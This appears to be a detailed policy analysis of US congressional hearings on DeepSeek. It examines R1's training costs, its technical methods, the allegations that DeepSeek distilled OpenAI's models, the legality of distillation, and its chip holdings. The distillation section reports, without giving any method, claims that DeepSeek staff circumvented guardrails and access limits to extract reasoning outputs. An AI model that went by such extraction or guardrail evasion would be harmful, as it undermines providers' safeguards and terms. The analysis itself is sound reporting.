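Many headlines gave $294,000 as the price of R1, repeating the earlier mistake on a smaller scale. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that this sum comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. The two runs together cost about $5.9 million. DeepSeek also used older A100 chips for preliminary tests on smaller models, which the table leaves out.

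If the figure is right, Patel and colleagues guessed wrong about the motive, since a run on 512 chips reveals very little about how many chips a company has. Going from a good chatbot to a reasoning model near the American frontier would also have taken only about 5 percent as much computing as training the chatbot.

### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek wrote in the V3 paper that its estimate excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to measure its contribution. The Interconnects newsletter's *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quoted this passage after a reader pointed it out, and attributed the confusion to the public reaction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made much the same complaint in *DeepSeek* in late January, rejecting the idea of a Chinese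 psychological operation because "we mostly did this to ourselves" by treating the computing cost of V3 as the full cost of creating R1. The answer to Babin's question had been public for more than two months when he asked it.

In his prepared testimony, *DeepSeek*, Allen wrote that the estimate also excluded the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. This was a small mistake, because the estimate included 5,000 GPU-hours of such training for V3, costing about $10,000. Allen's point holds for R1, whose further training was separate and larger.

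The $5.6 million figure leaves out much larger costs. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek employed about 150 people and allegedly offered some candidates more than $1.3 million. Multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving technique the company invented, took a team several months and a great deal of computing to develop. DeepSeek also had to obtain the chips. Patel and colleagues compared the $6 million to a single line in a product's bill of materials.

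Several people have tried to estimate the rest:

| Estimate | What it covers | Method |
|---|---|---|
| More than $500 million | Chips, over the company's history | Patel and colleagues' count of DeepSeek's and High-Flyer's chips |
| About $1.6 billion | All the servers | The same count, at the price of complete servers |
| $944 million | Running the servers | The same count, with operating costs |
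| "Hundreds of millions or billions" | Infrastructure and failed experiments | Allen's judgment; his testimony cites the SemiAnalysis figures |

All four findings depend heavily on the same source, SemiAnalysis's count of chips, which Allen described as coming from anonymous industry sources. Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* cites experts who put the "true compute costs" at close to half a billion dollars, which looks like the same estimate. The paper presents this figure as a challenge to the $6 million claim, but both can be correct, because the larger number covers years of hardware purchases and the smaller one covers about two months' use of some of that hardware.

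The $1.6 billion figure also overstates the cost of V3 and R1. High-Flyer used some of the same chips for trading, DeepSeek used others to serve customers, and servers bought for one model remain useful for the next. A fair estimate of the two models' development cost would include experiments, salaries, data and a share of the hardware. It would surely be many times $5.6 million and well below $1.6 billion, but no one outside the company can estimate it more precisely.

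The total is the relevant figure for a government asking whether a small, poorly funded team could have produced R1, and it shows that such a team could not have. The $5.9 million is more useful for estimating what a competitor that already had enough chips would pay to repeat the training using DeepSeek's published methods.

### Was V3 unusually cheap?

Many comparisons with American models set the cost of one DeepSeek training run against a rival's whole budget. Others use figures that are hard to interpret. For example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training his company's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, but it is unclear which runs and experiments he was counting.

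Meta provides a better comparison because it published its GPU-hours. It trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly the same number as V3. Willison's *DeepSeek v3* gives 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama, 11 times V3's total, and V3 appeared to be the stronger model. So DeepSeek's run was cheap compared with the American company's run for a model released only five months earlier.

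In a footnote to his written testimony, Fist estimated that V3 cost about a tenth as much as equivalent American models developed eight months earlier. But he noted that the cost of a given level of performance falls about fourfold each year across the industry, and concluded that V3 "wasn't too far off" the trend.

His own numbers don't quite support this. If costs fall fourfold each year, they fall about 2.5 times in eight months, so a tenfold saving would put DeepSeek well ahead of the trend. The gap is smaller if costs fall faster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks they fall as much as tenfold a year, or about 4.6 times in eight months. The tenfold saving also depends on an outside estimate of the computing used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Patel and colleagues say only that the training cost tens of millions of dollars. If Anthropic spent $26 million on it, V3 was on Amodei's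 trend.

DeepSeek was probably somewhat ahead of where the industry would have been anyway, but not by the factor of 20 or more that comes from comparing $5.6 million with "much more" than $100 million.

### The methods Baird asked about

Baird asked what DeepSeek's reported innovations were and how the United States could use them.

The largest saving came from a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary, "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. A typical layer of V3 has 256 experts from which the router picks eight, plus one more that processes every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about 5.5 percent, on any one token. This lets it store a lot of knowledge while keeping the computation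 per token low.

Llama 3.1 405B is dense, meaning that it uses all 405 billion parameters for each token, about 11 times as many as V3. Training it also took 11 times as many GPU-hours on about the same amount of text. The difference in design therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference in GPU-hours.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. Developers usually correct this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but the penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted the router to send fewer tokens to busy experts and more to idle ones. The experts also sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips, which is difficult on the H800 because its links were slowed.

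*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the basic idea to Google's GShard translation system of 2020 and to Mixtral, a language model from the French company Mistral. DeepSeek had described its own version in January 2024, a year before the panic.

The second method was lower-precision arithmetic. Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the work, which halves the memory each number needs and lets the chip do up to twice as many calculations per second. Rounding errors can build up over a run of several weeks, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts at higher precision. According to Patel and colleagues, leading American laboratories had been training this way for some time.

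DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict more than one upcoming token at a time, so that it learned more from the same text. V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the model's running record of a conversation by about 93 percent, according to Patel and colleagues. This compression mainly makes the model cheaper to run, so it does little to explain the $5.6 million training cost.

R1 depended on a different technique, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. DeepSeek's version is called group relative policy optimization. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. In mathematics, a program checks each final answer against the correct one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. The method then scores each answer against the others in its group:

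score = (answer's reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce the steps in the right answers and less likely to produce those in the wrong ones. Limits on the size of each change keep a lucky guess from shifting the model too far. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

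The older standard method needs a second large network to predict how well the model should do on each question. DeepSeek used the group's average instead, which requires less computing. A program can check the answers, so the company also did not need people to write model solutions for this stage. During this training, R1-Zero's score on a difficult American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 on several thousand readable examples before applying reinforcement learning again.

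Baird heard almost none of this. Fist correctly told him that most of the innovations had come with V3, that they made better use of chips, and that American laboratories were adopting them because DeepSeek had published them, but he didn't name any. Stoyanovich named mixture of experts and said that people assume American companies use it too, but "there's no way for us to check this".

That was true of closed models such as OpenAI's, but not of American models in general. Elon Musk's xAI had published the weights of a mixture-of-experts model, Grok-1, in March 2024, and Meta had released two more, both called Llama 4, three days before the hearing. Neither witness mentioned reinforcement learning to Baird, although it was what distinguished R1 from V3.

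Baird ran out of time before Allen could answer, but Allen's written testimony addressed the question. He wrote that American firms already understood some of DeepSeek's improvements but had kept them private, that others were new, and that the public thought all of them were new. He had also told Subramanyam that DeepSeek's cost advantages came entirely from algorithms and model design, so American companies could now copy them.

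Fist gave Kennedy a different recommendation, federal research into new kinds of hardware such as chips that calculate with light. That research may well deserve funding, but it has little to do with how DeepSeek saved money, which was by writing better software for existing Nvidia chips.

### Obernolte's two comparisons

Obernolte opened the hearing by wrongly calling R1 "the first non-American reasoning AI model". DeepSeek had released a preview of a smaller reasoning model, R1-Lite, in November 2024, and Alibaba had published the weights of another, QwQ-32B-Preview, later that month. The claim that R1 was the first such model from outside the United States to come close to OpenAI's o1 would have been easier to defend and just as worrying for his purposes.

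He also said that Google had a new open-weight model with 98 percent of R1's performance "for just 3% of the cost". The transcript calls it "Gemini three", but he must have meant Gemma 3, which Google had released in March 2025. (Gemini is Google's family of closed models.)

Both percentages almost certainly come from a chart that Google published with Gemma 3. It showed ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The largest Gemma 3 model was rated 1338, which is 98 percent of R1's 1363. The chart also showed Google's estimate that Gemma 3 needed one H100 chip to run and R1 needed 32, so Gemma 3 needed about 3 percent as many.

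The 3 percent figure concerned the hardware for running the models, not training. Obernolte cited it in reply to the claim that DeepSeek had matched American models at lower cost, and most listeners would have thought of the well-known $5.6 million training cost. They might have concluded that Google had trained a model for less than $200,000.

The 3 percent figure is misleading even as a comparison of running costs. R1 needs many chips mainly because all 671 billion of its parameters have to fit in memory, but those chips can serve many users at once. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, compared with 27 billion for Gemma 3, so the gap in computing per token is much smaller than 32 to 1. R1 does write longer answers, which adds to its cost, but the chart did not measure that.

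The 98 percent figure is no better, because Chatbot Arena ratings have no natural zero and dividing one by another is meaningless. If the site added 1,000 points to every rating, Gemma 3 would rise to 99 percent of R1's rating without improving. The difference between ratings is meaningful, and R1's 25-point lead implies that users would prefer its answer about 54 percent of the time. That is a very good result for a small model in everyday conversation. The gap was large on the difficult problems R1 was known for. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and Gemma 3 scored 42.4 percent.

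Obernolte could have cited much better evidence that an American company could compete with DeepSeek on price. Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, a month before R1. Patel and colleagues found it considerably cheaper to use than R1 and ahead of it on the few test results that Google had reported. The model was closed, so it would not have helped his argument about open weights.

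## The Select Committee's finding that DeepSeek distilled American models

DeepSeek probably used OpenAI's models to help develop R1, against OpenAI's terms. The Select Committee called this "highly likely" on 16 April 2025, and disclosures by American companies since then have made it more plausible. But nobody has published evidence of how much this contributed to R1, and DeepSeek's account of how R1 learned to reason suggests that OpenAI's models contributed fairly little to that ability. Members still spoke of theft, while two witnesses who disagreed sharply about DeepSeek both called the practice a legal gray area.

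### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and then picks one. A developer can train a second model (the student) to learn from the first (the teacher) using all those probabilities or only the text the teacher writes.

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google popularized training on probabilities in 2015. Suppose the teacher has to continue the sentence "She put the cup on the", and picks "table":

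| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push if the student sees the probabilities | Push if the student sees only the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| table | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| counter | 0.25 | 0.10 | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| shelf | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| anything else | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.35 | −0.40 |

Training changes the student's score for each word in proportion to the target minus the student's current probability. The targets are the teacher's probabilities when those are available. With only the text, the target is 1 for "table" and 0 for every other word, so training lowers the score for "counter" even though the student's probability for it is already too low.

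Such errors even out over many answers, because the teacher will write "counter" in about a quarter of them, but this takes a lot of text. A hundred answers to the same prompt would typically leave an error of about four percentage points in the estimate for just this one word in one sentence. The teacher's probabilities give the exact figure immediately.

OpenAI can train its own smaller models on the probabilities a larger model assigns to each possible next token. A paying customer normally can't, because the service returns text and, at most, the probabilities of a few leading candidates. Different companies' models also tend to split text into different tokens, so their probabilities would not line up. An outsider therefore has to collect written answers to train on, which can still work very well because the outsider chooses the questions and each answer may run to hundreds of tokens.

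The most valuable part of a reasoning model's output for distillation is the reasoning before the answer. A student model trained only on the answer to a competition problem learns one fact, but with two pages of working it also learns how to set up the problem, notice a mistake and start again, which it can apply to other problems. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning and showed users only a summary, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Obtaining that hidden reasoning would therefore be more serious than collecting ordinary ChatGPT answers.

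A developer can also use the teacher model to grade the student's answers, then train the student to produce more answers like those that scored well. This training may include no text written by the teacher, so some researchers wouldn't call it distillation.

### The distillation DeepSeek announced

DeepSeek openly distilled R1 into six smaller models by training existing Meta and Alibaba models on about 800,000 examples, most of which contained R1's written reasoning. DeepSeek owned R1, so it didn't need anyone's permission to use its answers.

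The results show that written reasoning is valuable training data. A 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model trained on these examples solved about 73 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained an Alibaba model of the same size with reinforcement learning, it solved 47 percent. These results gave DeepSeek strong reason to want o1's reasoning as well.

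No member clearly confused this open distillation with the alleged distillation of OpenAI's models. No member or witness discussed the six small models at the January, April and May 2025 hearings. Lutnick came closest in January, when he combined DeepSeek's use of Meta's published models with his accusation of theft. In Hendrix and Lennett's unofficial transcript of the April hearing, Obernolte says that DeepSeek distilled its models from "open AI systems", which could be read as open-weight models, but he almost certainly said "OpenAI".

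### What the committee had to go on

The third of four findings in the Select Committee's report *DeepSeek Unmasked* was that DeepSeek had distilled American models. The committee said that DeepSeek's staff had evaded the limits American companies place on access to their models. It based the finding on a written statement from OpenAI and on meetings with American industry leaders, who said they had "high confidence" that the distillation had occurred. It did not name these leaders, and it quoted only part of OpenAI's statement, which it kept on file.

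OpenAI made four separate claims, and they are not equally strong:

- DeepSeek employees "circumvented guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs".
- R1 showed "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" like those of OpenAI's models.
- DeepSeek employees used OpenAI's models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data.
- DeepSeek "likely also used leading open-source AI models" to produce training data.

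The claim about reasoning outputs is the most serious, and OpenAI could check it against its own records of who asked what. But OpenAI wrote only that such outputs "can be used" for distillation. In the part quoted, it did not say that DeepSeek had trained R1 on them, or how many DeepSeek had collected. The number matters because a few hundred outputs would suggest that DeepSeek was studying a rival, while a few hundred thousand would suggest that it was assembling a training set.

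The similar phrasing is weaker evidence, because text from OpenAI's models is common on the web and models that different companies train to check their own work may end up with similar phrasing. The allegation that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models for grading and filtering is more specific and fits how laboratories work, though it would make those models more a tool for developing R1 than a template for it. Using open-weight models may not have involved any wrongdoing, depending on their licenses.

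OpenAI was also a competitor with an interest in showing that R1 was derivative, so the committee had reason to ask it for numbers and dates and to publish any it received. That interest is not enough to dismiss OpenAI's statement, because only the company that runs a service can see most misuse of it.

### How the hedge disappeared

The committee described the same finding in several ways, even within one report. The heading in the body refers to "potential" distillation, while the text below it calls distillation highly likely and a violation of terms of service. The executive summary calls the techniques "unlawful" and describes DeepSeek as "stealing". The House Select Committee on China (2025) reproduced only that summary on the report's web page, so visitors who did not open the full document saw only the harsher version.

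The two parties then issued nearly identical press releases that differed by one important word. House Select Committee on China Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) states that the model was "likely" trained on unlawfully obtained material. The Republicans' version, House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), omits "likely." Neither party included distillation in its list of key findings.

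| Document | Date | Wording | Degree of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, heading in the body | 16 April 2025 | "Potential Unauthorized Distillation" | Possible |
| Report, body | 16 April 2025 | "violating U.S. companies' terms of service" | Highly likely |
| Report, summary | 16 April 2025 | "used unlawful model distillation techniques" | Highly likely |
| Democrats' press release | 16 April 2025 | "likely trained using material unlawfully obtained" | Likely |
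| Republicans' press release | 16 April 2025 | "trained using material unlawfully obtained" | Certain |
| Moolenaar's letter to Lutnick | 28 January 2026 | "steals intellectual property from frontier U.S. AI firms" | Certain |

In the letter, which the House Select Committee on China (2026) published, Moolenaar cited the April 2025 report as his source, but the report had not reached that conclusion. He also used the present tense, describing stealing as something DeepSeek does, while the committee's judgment was about how the company had built one model.

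Three months later, the House Select Committee on China partly restored the hedge. In a broader April 2026 report on how China gets AI technology, it repeated that distillation had been "highly likely", but in the introduction it wrote that its 2025 investigation had "revealed" that Chinese models benefited from capabilities extracted from American ones.

### The evidence since April 2025

DeepSeek answered the accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1 along with the reviewers' questions and the company's replies. It told the reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3, the base model for R1, was trained on web pages, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added such text on purpose.

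DeepSeek's denial covers the charge that it trained R1 on o1's reasoning, but not OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees used OpenAI's models to grade answers and prepare data. The reviewers could not check the denial because DeepSeek has not published the training data.

DeepSeek also cited an experiment in which it applied its reinforcement-learning method to a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1 became public. The model improved greatly and overtook much larger models that do not reason in steps. Because it predated o1's release, it could not have learned this from o1's answers. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, told *Nature* that he could not completely rule out that R1 had used OpenAI's examples, but other laboratories' attempts to repeat the method suggested to him that DeepSeek had not needed them.

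In February 2026, OpenAI told the Select Committee in a memo that most of the unauthorized distillation on its platform seemed to come from China, and that DeepSeek had taken steps to disguise where its requests came from. OpenAI also warned that copied models often lose their safeguards, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Moolenaar extended the accusation from companies to the Chinese Communist Party, saying "this is part of the CCP's playbook: steal, copy, and kill".

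Anthropic reported the same month that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models in violation of its rules. This evidence matters because it comes from Anthropic's own records rather than OpenAI's, but Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges, around 1 percent, to DeepSeek. Google also described a sharp rise in attempts to extract capabilities from its Gemini models, though not only from China.

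If each of the 150,000 exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million tokens, or about 0.002 percent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. But 150,000 good examples would be plenty for later stages of training. DeepSeek used only 800,000 examples to turn ordinary small models into good reasoning models, and several thousand to make R1's reasoning readable.

The greater difficulty is that the House Select Committee on China gave no dates for the exchanges when it summarized these disclosures in April 2026. DeepSeek had finished R1 by January 2025, so anything it did with Claude after that is not direct evidence about R1. The disclosures do make it more plausible that DeepSeek was willing to break an American company's terms, and that OpenAI's account of events in 2024 was broadly right.

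Yusuf Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, went further, telling the committee at a hearing on 16 April 2026 that independent reporting had corroborated its 2025 finding, which he described as a finding that DeepSeek created R1 from OpenAI's models. There is now a good case that DeepSeek used American models without permission, but the case that it created R1 from them is not much stronger than it was.

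### How much of R1 distillation can explain

DeepSeek built R1 in stages, and American models could have contributed more to some of them than to others:

| Stage | What the model learned from | What American models could have added |
|---|---|---|
| V3's main training | 14.8 trillion tokens of text | ChatGPT answers copied from the web, as DeepSeek admits |
| R1-Zero | Its own attempts, checked by programs | Nothing directly |
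| R1's first examples | Several thousand readable solutions | Possibly a good deal |
| R1's second set of examples | About 800,000, mostly from an earlier version of R1 | Grading and filtering |
| Final reinforcement learning | Program checks and models of human preference | Grading |

R1-Zero is the best evidence against a large role for distillation. It scored 77.9 percent on the mathematics competition without training on worked examples at that stage, and the finished R1 scored 79.8 percent. The training stages in which R1 could have learned directly from o1's reasoning therefore account for about two points on this test. Those stages improved R1's writing and general usefulness more, which helped make the chatbot popular, but officials in Washington were mainly worried about its reasoning.

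V3 is a weak point in this argument. Reinforcement learning strengthens abilities a model already shows occasionally, and a model trained on many worked solutions by ChatGPT may start with more to strengthen. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many of these solutions were in V3's training data. The argument also relies on DeepSeek's description of its own training, although other groups have since used the method successfully on other models.

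Copied answers also cannot explain V3's design, its 8-bit arithmetic or the software that coped with the H800's slow links. In his January 2026 letter, Moolenaar credited DeepSeek's efficiency partly to technical help from Nvidia, and quoted the company on the "co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". That is hard to reconcile with his committee's report, which described an "imitation AI model". Distillation may well have saved DeepSeek months of work and some failed experiments. On the public evidence, it was a shortcut in R1's development, and DeepSeek could probably have built a similar model without it.

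### Three conclusions drawn on 8 April

Obernolte opened the House Science hearing by saying that the reports of distillation had a "silver lining" because they demonstrated that Chinese AI development "remains reliant on our innovations". But he had just said that DeepSeek "reportedly" distilled its models, and a report of this kind cannot establish such a general claim. Using a rival's model shows that the model was useful, but to show reliance, Obernolte needed some reason to think that DeepSeek would have failed without it. The experiment on the Alibaba model later suggested that it would not have.

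He was right that DeepSeek relied heavily on American work, especially Nvidia's chips and published research. OpenAI had also shown with o1 that the approach could succeed, which helps even a competitor that copies nothing. But by April, American laboratories were also adopting methods that DeepSeek had published.

McCormick thought that copying could narrow China's gap but would not help it "actually surpass us". This is roughly true of a student model that only imitates its teacher. If the teacher gets a kind of problem right 60 percent of the time, a student trained on all its answers will tend toward 60 percent. But the student's developer can ask the teacher each question several times and train the student only on answers that a program has confirmed are correct. The student may then do better than its teacher. After that, the developer can apply reinforcement learning, which needs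 no teacher.

McCormick supported his view with the history of Soviet chipmaking, in which copying American designs left the country further and further behind. The comparison is weak because a copied chip design did not give Soviet engineers a factory that could make the next chip, whereas a distilled model already works and its owner can keep improving it.

A developer that copies other models can also succeed without taking the lead. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee reported that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, partly because of their cost and near-frontier performance. Customers used these models even though they were a few months behind.

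The third conclusion came from a witness, Gregory Allen, who told Kennedy that anyone could download DeepSeek's models, and "this is how you can determine" that the company had distilled them with data from OpenAI. Allen was the most reliable witness that day on cost and chips, but he overstated this point. A model's weights contain no list of its training data. Researchers can test whether the model predicts text in OpenAI's style unusually well, but this evidence has the same weakness as the chatbot calling itself ChatGPT, because the text it learned from may have come from public web pages rather than from OpenAI's service.

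Access records can tell the two apart, and OpenAI has those. Kennedy did not challenge Allen's claim and went on to ask about privacy.

### The Judiciary hearing on trade secrets

A month later, on 7 May, the House Judiciary Committee's intellectual property subcommittee had a better opportunity to ask whether distillation was theft, at a hearing on trade secrets in AI. Two of the five witnesses were well placed to answer: John Villasenor, who teaches law and engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Christopher Mohr, president and chief legal officer of a software industry association. According to the official record, the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), no member asked either of them about distillation.

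Darrell Issa (R-CA), the chairman, said in his opening statement that DeepSeek "contains models that clearly were taken from OpenAI and other sets". That is wrong even on OpenAI's account. Taking a model would mean copying its weights, and OpenAI had accused DeepSeek only of misusing its models' output. Hank Johnson (D-GA), the senior Democrat, was much more careful, saying that "others argue" that DeepSeek had, at a minimum, violated OpenAI's terms of service.

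Deborah Ross (D-NC) asked Benjamin Jensen, a defense specialist at CSIS, whether DeepSeek's progress came from local innovation or from the replication or theft of American research. Jensen, who had already called DeepSeek's methods "intellectual looting", replied, "It's straight-up stealing". A few sentences later he called the same conduct "at minimum a legal gray area" and deferred to the legal experts, but Ross did not put the question to them.

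Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board, said she had no inside information about the company's investigation. Based on public information, she thought DeepSeek had followed a fairly standard procedure "as one small part of their overall process". She said many American developers did the same, and that DeepSeek had also been "genuinely innovating". She agreed with Jensen about the legal gray area.

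Most of the remaining questions concerned immigration, cybersecurity and research funding. Issa returned to distillation at the end, though he called it "diffusion". He asked whether Chinese companies that can use American models as a service are getting what the United States is trying to deny them by holding back chips. They are in part, because every answer they collect is the product of computing that somebody else has paid for. Jensen said yes, and suggested declassifying intelligence for use in court and, in extreme cases, digital sabotage overseas. Toner suggested asking the American companies how they monitor the use of their models.

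Issa had taken a different position on using other people's property at the Science hearing in April. He complained that China takes all the data it wants and pays nothing, and concluded that American models should be able to ingest all data too, "regardless of being paid". Julia Stoyanovich told him that American companies also take everyone's data without explaining how they use it. Someone can consistently hold that training on published books is fair but evading a company's access limits is not. However, Issa never explained the difference, which is central to the legal question.

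### Whether distillation breaks the law

The clearest violation is of OpenAI's contract with its customers, which forbids them to use its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" and also forbids automated extraction. OpenAI can close a violator's account or sue for damages. If it sued, it would have to prove how much money R1 had cost it and then collect from a company in Hangzhou. The terms also bind only those who accept them, so a developer that finds ChatGPT's answers on a public web page probably hasn't breached them.

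Copyright does little to help OpenAI. OpenAI's terms assign whatever rights exist in an answer to the customer who asked for it, and a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. Copyright also protects particular wording rather than abilities such as solving equations.

American AI companies have a further reason to avoid this argument. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* pointed out that they face lawsuits accusing them of taking protected work to train their own models. The companies answer that such training is fair use. In June 2025 two federal judges in California largely accepted that defense for training on books, although one refused to extend it to a library of pirated copies. OpenAI could hardly defend its own training this way while claiming that training on its answers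 infringes copyright.

Trade-secret law offers a more promising claim. It protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, against anyone who obtains it by improper means such as misrepresentation. The reasoning that OpenAI hides is a good candidate for a secret, unlike the answers it sells to the public, so its statement about "reasoning outputs" matters legally as well as technically. OpenAI could also cite a 2020 appeals court decision about a company that had copied millions of insurance quotes from a competitor's free website. The court held that taking a large enough share of a secret database could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote.

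DeepSeek would reply that it had reverse-engineered a product, which the federal trade-secret statute expressly allows. OpenAI would also have to identify exactly which secret it had lost. Villasenor told the Judiciary subcommittee that a company may own a secret in an algorithm its own staff don't understand, but must work out what the algorithm is before it can sue over it. This would be a serious obstacle for a company claiming that a rival had copied the way its model reasons.

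The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to use a computer without authorization or to exceed one's authorized access. In 2021 the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in the case of a police officer who took money to look up a license plate. He was entitled to use the database, so his improper purpose did not make the search a crime under the Act. By the same reasoning, a customer in good standing who trains a rival model on OpenAI's answers has probably not committed computer fraud.

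Someone whom the company has shut out is in a worse legal position. An appeals court held in 2016 that a firm broke the Act by continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. If DeepSeek's staff got around access limits, as the Select Committee reported, prosecutors could argue that they broke the Act too, but would still need a defendant they could bring to court. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a Chinese article on the American response to distillation, lists this as a weakness of the Act and adds that trade-secret plaintiffs would struggle to connect a model's outputs with a competitor's abilities.

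The House Select Committee on China was premature in using the word "unlawful" in its 2025 summary. DeepSeek had very likely broken a contract and may have broken the law, but no court had ruled on it and the committee cited no statute. A year later the committee came close to admitting this when it explained that it was using the word "steal" in a "broader strategic sense", and that some of the conduct it described exploited "newer seams that existing law does not always reach cleanly". The remark also covered other matters, such as servicing chipmaking machines, but it fits distillation at least as well as any of them.

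### What Congress had done by December 2026

In 2025 the Select Committee asked for little more on distillation than federal security standards to help American developers protect their models. By April 2026 it wanted the government to treat unauthorized distillation as industrial espionage. It asked Congress to have the State Department refer suitable cases to prosecutors and to have BIS consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List.

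The committee also proposed defining such distillation as a "controlled technology transfer". The definition would sensibly cover evading access controls and using false credentials, but it would also cover any breach of terms that prohibit training a competing model. Private companies could then change what the government controls by editing their terms of service. If Toner was right that many American developers also do such distillation, lawmakers would have to explain why it is espionage only when a Chinese company does it.

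In the same month, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China, among others, of industrial-scale distillation in a memo described by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He warned that the resulting products could appear to match American ones "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. His claim was more careful than those most members had made, since it allows that a distilled model may be worse than its scores suggest.

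No penalties had followed by the autumn. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, noted in mid-October that the government had put no Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation. A week later, Derek Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported on a proposal for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to advise companies on protecting themselves. This guidance would help developers defend their models but would not settle whether distillation is illegal.

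The main bill on the subject was H.R. 8283, which aimed to deter the theft of American models. Huxiu, a Chinese website, reported in July that the House had passed it, but that report is weak evidence of a vote in Congress. The bill had apparently not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to pass it.

Five days later, Moolenaar and the chairman of the Homeland Security Committee released their joint report, announced in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). They again recommended imposing costs on "illicit extraction" and found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rested on capabilities extracted from American models. In April 2025, the Select Committee had said only that DeepSeek had very likely done this.

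## Which chips DeepSeek had, and the Select Committee's inquiry into Nvidia

At the House Science hearing on 8 April 2025, Brian Babin asked whether DeepSeek had used Chinese or American chips, and whether it had acquired them before the export controls took effect or by evading them. Gregory Allen answered that, according to the best reporting, DeepSeek had about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. All of them were American, but only the H100 had, in his words, "always been illegal to export to China".

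Allen also distinguished between the chips DeepSeek had and the chips it had trained on. He found it credible that the company trained V3 on H800s, and said it had bought many of them while Nvidia could still sell them. He told Babin that a later ban "doesn't mean everything that you've already sold magically disappears". In Hendrix and Lennett's transcript, he puts the period of legal sales at a year, which is how long BIS took to revise its rule, but the H800 was on sale for only the last seven months of that year.

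The Select Committee published its own answer eight days later. It used the same estimate as Allen but left many readers thinking that DeepSeek had obtained its chips illegally.

### Where the estimate came from

The numbers come from the SemiAnalysis article of 31 January 2025, in which Patel and colleagues wrote that they "believe" DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. They estimated that about 10,000 were H100s and about 10,000 were H800s, which leaves 30,000 H20s. The free part of the article does not explain how they counted and refers readers to a paid product for details. Allen told Babin that Patel and colleagues had spoken to people in China's supply chain.

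Some people assumed the 50,000 Hoppers were all H100s. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC in January that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Patel and colleagues warned against this assumption, which would make the number of suspicious chips five times as large.

The Select Committee reached a total of 60,000 by adding 10,000 older A100s to the figure of 50,000, which covers only Hopper chips. According to Patel and colleagues, High-Flyer bought the A100s in 2021, before the United States restricted any AI chips. The committee was right to include them, but it described the total as "at least 60,000", and its press release said "over 60,000", although SemiAnalysis had given a rough central estimate, not a minimum.

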